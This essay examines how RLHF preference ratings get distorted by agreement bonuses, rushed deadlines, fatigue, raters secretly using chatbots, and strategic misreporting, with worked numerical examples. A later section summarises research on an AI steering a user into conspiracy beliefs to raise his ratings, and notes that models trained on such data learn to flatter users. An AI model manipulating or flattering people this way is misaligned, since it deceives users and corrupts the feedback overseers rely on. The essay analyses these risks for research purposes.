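Many comparisons have no known right answer, so a company may judge raters by how often they agree with each other. Suppose it pays a bonus each time a rater matches the majority. A rater who prefers B but thinks most others prefer A can then expect to earn more by reporting A. If 25 of every 30 raters who prefer B do this, the share of raters reporting A rises from 70% to 95%. The fitted gap between A and B rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, although nobody's preference has changed.

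| | Honest reports | Reports with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing A | 70% | 95% |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 58% | 90.5% |
| Trained model's use of A | 84% | 99.7% |

The third row shows a large improvement in agreement, which would please a manager. The last row shows how this could affect the AI. Developers train a model to earn high scores while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the model originally gave A and B equally often. The model would then give B, which 30% of raters preferred, about one time in six with honest ratings and about one time in 360 with the bonus.

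The exaggerated gap matters when training weighs A's advantage against something else, such as a safety penalty, or when the developer wants the model to keep some variety. A developer who only wants to know which answer is more popular can ignore it, because A wins either way.

Raters can also be wrong about what the majority prefers. If 60% prefer a short answer but most assume their colleagues like long ones, the bonus could produce a large majority for the long answer. Raters would then take the results as proof that they had guessed right. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much such bonuses change real preference ratings. A company could measure this by paying the bonus to a random half of its raters and giving both halves the same comparisons.

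### Short deadlines and vague instructions

Time limits can do more damage than a bonus for agreement because they can change which answer wins. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said the estimate was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

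According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, workers rating Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 sometimes had only minutes to respond, and Google's guidelines told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

Suppose one answer gives a wrong dose confidently and another gives the right dose with some hesitation. Perhaps 10% of raters choose the confident answer when they have time to look up the dose, and perhaps 60% when they don't. Without that time, the confident answer's fitted advantage would rise from −2.20 to 0.41, so training would begin to favour the wrong dose. Hiring more hurried raters would make the developer more confident in this result without correcting it.

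*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends setting realistic deadlines, paying raters in a way that doesn't penalise careful thought, and reviewing unusually fast ratings. Better deadlines and pay address the cause of rushed ratings. Checking for speed is less reliable, because a rater who learns about the check can leave a task open without working on it.

Giving raters more time doesn't help if they interpret the instructions differently. Two raters may both want honest, useful answers, but one thinks a "helpful" answer gives the user what they asked for, while the other thinks it corrects a mistaken assumption in the question. Their ratings then look like a conflict of values. Paying them a bonus for agreement could hide this confusion without resolving it, because both would learn to rate by whichever interpretation seemed more common.

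### Tired and stressed raters

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides some direct evidence of fatigue, though its three annotators were labelling the sentiment of texts, not rating AI answers. They worked in batches, and at the beginning they gave the same label an average of 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row. In the sixth and seventh batches, the average was between 1.7 and 1.9. From the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between the annotators fell most steeply, two of the three also produced more runs of at least five identical labels.

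Runs of the same label can get longer because the texts have changed, even if the rater is still thinking about each one. If texts arrive in random order and every label is correct, runs average 1.5 when three labels are equally common. The average rises to about 1.8 when one label suits 60% of the texts and the other two suit 20% each. The drop in agreement makes fatigue more likely. So does the third person's weaker and less consistent trend, since a change in the texts alone should have affected everyone. But three people are too few to estimate how quickly raters tire in general.

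When tired raters choose at random, they mostly add noise and shrink the gaps between scores. Stress could instead push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under lasting strain may come to reward different answers. They adapt the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the rater's state, then average over the states raters were in when they chose.

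Suppose rested raters split evenly between a measured reply to an upset user and a very soothing one, while 70% of strained raters choose the soothing reply. If half the ratings come from strained people, the soothing reply wins 60% of the time and its score is 0.41 higher. Collecting a million more ratings under the same conditions would make the 0.41 more precise but no smaller. Checking whether raters agree would not catch the problem either, because strained raters may agree with each other.

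Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and report no measured effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from people who screen harmful content, though the same workers may also rate ordinary answers. Companies could test the idea cheaply by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, or before and after they review distressing material. Outsiders mostly can't run this test, because public datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

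### Raters who use AI to do the work

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model on a text summarisation task. That estimate is now dated, since chatbots have become far more capable and common, and it covered only one writing task on one platform. No comparable recent figure seems to exist for people who rate AI answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes a survey that asked researchers what signs had made them suspect AI use in their own studies, and whether they had used AI to fill in the survey. Their answers can show how researchers are coping, but they leave out any AI use that nobody noticed.

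Some contractors paid to train AI still use AI to do the work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that brokers have dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for this. One contractor said people do it "all the time". Another, who lost the job for it, admitted to needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work.

The contractors who review ratings check for AI use by looking for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and very quick work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI or AI detectors, describing the detectors as unreliable. Reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, in case people learn to hide the signs. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but an honest rater who often uses dashes may never learn why a reviewer distrusts her. Reviewers can at least examine a written critique, but if a rater asks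 a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on that one, the time taken may be the only sign.

AI-assisted ratings can be useful. Developers deliberately use AI models as judges, and a good model may spot a factual error that a hurried person would miss. But when raters use AI without disclosing it, the developer has paid for a human opinion and wrongly believes it has one. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but 30% of ratings come from a chatbot that always picks the longer one. The longer answer then gets 65% of the votes and a score 0.62 higher.

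Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task, but its statement did not cover the ratings that person had already submitted. OpenAI uses this kind of work to improve its models, so some of them may well have learned from ratings made by another AI. No public evidence links a particular change in a model to such ratings.

### Sabotage and strategic ratings

A few raters want to influence the model, much as players of the ultimatum game gave up money to teach an AI fairness. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes choose answers at random and sometimes deliberately pick the worst, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people also rate answers.

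The contractor is probably right about simple sabotage. If one rater in 20 always chose the answer they liked less, reports of A in the earlier example would fall from 70% to 68%, and the gap would fall from 0.85 to 0.75. But more raters than that may have a motive. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

A rater who understands the training method could do much more harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate what each rater values and then choose the AI behaviour with the highest average value. They prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose a rater wants answers that favour her political party, and only those answers have footnotes. If she pretends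 to care strongly about footnotes, she can pull the model towards her party even though every other rater dislikes the politics.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With ten raters, it might deliver only a tenth of what honest ratings could have achieved. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

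Using the median can avoid this result in more favourable conditions. Suppose five raters say how cautious an assistant should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both the average and the median are 5. If the last rater says 10 instead of 7, the average rises to 5.6, but the median stays at 5. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that misreporting never helps in such a case if each rater only wants the median to be closer to their true rating.

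Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates each rater's values separately, then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Raters have less to gain from lying as they each supply more comparisons, provided these cover a wide enough range of answers. But this guarantee also requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer.

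Other researchers have designed payments that make honest rating the best strategy for raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many settings, but that objection is weaker for raters who are already paid.

The larger problem is that these methods mostly address raters who care how the AI turns out. Katya didn't know whose AI she was training. She cared about having work the next day, as many raters presumably do. Taking the median doesn't correct for the bonus for agreement, because when 95% of raters report A, the median is also A.

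### When AI changes what people prefer

In the cases so far, each rater has had a settled preference that she might misreport. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* what an AI should aim for if it can change the preference itself. They argue that training always involves a choice about whose preferences count, including whether to follow a person's preferences from before or after the AI influenced them. Developers who treat preferences as fixed still make this choice without noticing.

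In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this now and would rate the first step at −100. Once he believes the theories, he would rate each further step at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, influencing him for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, including these five:

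| Preferences that count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His final preferences | Converts him even in one step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he began as one | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
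| One chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which set is right |
| Only changes that every possible Bob accepts | Does nothing | May rule out useful help |

They consider ordinary RLHF closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered a rater or hid a problem from her, it has already influenced her judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence from existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. Models trained on these choices can learn to flatter. OpenAI instructs raters to mark flattery down.

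Reading AI answers all day could also change a rater's taste more slowly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a plain paragraph to a bulleted list in January, but after a year of reading lists, 60% prefer the list. The fitted gap in favour of the paragraph goes from 0.41 to −0.41. If the developer retrains on the new ratings, the model will produce more lists, which raters will then read. Keeping the January ratings avoids this feedback loop, but may ignore raters who have discovered that lists are easier to use.

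Carroll and colleagues argue convincingly that one must choose between a person's earlier and later preferences, since in their examples no answer satisfies both. But the examples are deliberately simple, and they can't show how often AI changes real raters' preferences or by how much. To detect gradual changes, a company could have its raters repeat some of January's comparisons in December and give the same comparisons to new raters. If the experienced raters' answers had changed but the new raters' answers matched those from January, the work would be a more likely cause than fashion. The new raters would also need to have rarely used chatbots.

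### When a shared standard solves the problem

Developers can reply that they never wanted raters' private tastes. They write instructions to replace those tastes with a shared standard, as an exam board does when it gives teachers a marking scheme. A teacher who follows the scheme isn't misreporting which essay she preferred. On this view, ratings that differ from private preferences are not distorted, because ratings should be compared with what the system needs.

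This reply succeeds when the instructions determine which answer is better and raters have the time and knowledge to apply them. Suppose the guide requires any answer about a drug dose to mention the patient's kidney function, and only A does. If 70% of raters chose A before training on the guide and 95% do afterwards, the larger gap is an improvement, because the raters who switched corrected a mistake. These figures are the same as in the example of the bonus for agreement, so nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether raters had learned the rule or copied the majority.

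The reply is much weaker for an instruction such as "appropriately warm". A British rater and an American one may both follow it sincerely and disagree. If the company then rewards agreement, the standard becomes whatever raters think their colleagues mean by warmth. The detailed lists of criteria that experts wrote on Katya's first project leave less room for such guessing, though the experts still have to decide how much each item matters.

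A company can find out which situation it is in by mixing in comparisons that the guide's writers have already judged and explained, and paying raters for matching those judgments instead of the majority. If raters agree with each other but not with the writers, they have probably settled on a standard of their own. If the writers disagree with each other, the guide isn't yet clear enough to replace personal taste.

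The argument of Carroll and colleagues applies even to a clear standard. The standard is still one chosen set of preferences, the fourth row of the table, and whoever wrote the guide now makes the choice. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but finding such a standard is hard in complex situations. For drug doses, most users would probably accept a standard written by pharmacists. They have less reason to accept a company's view of how warm a chatbot should be with a lonely person, particularly if the company earns more when that person keeps talking.
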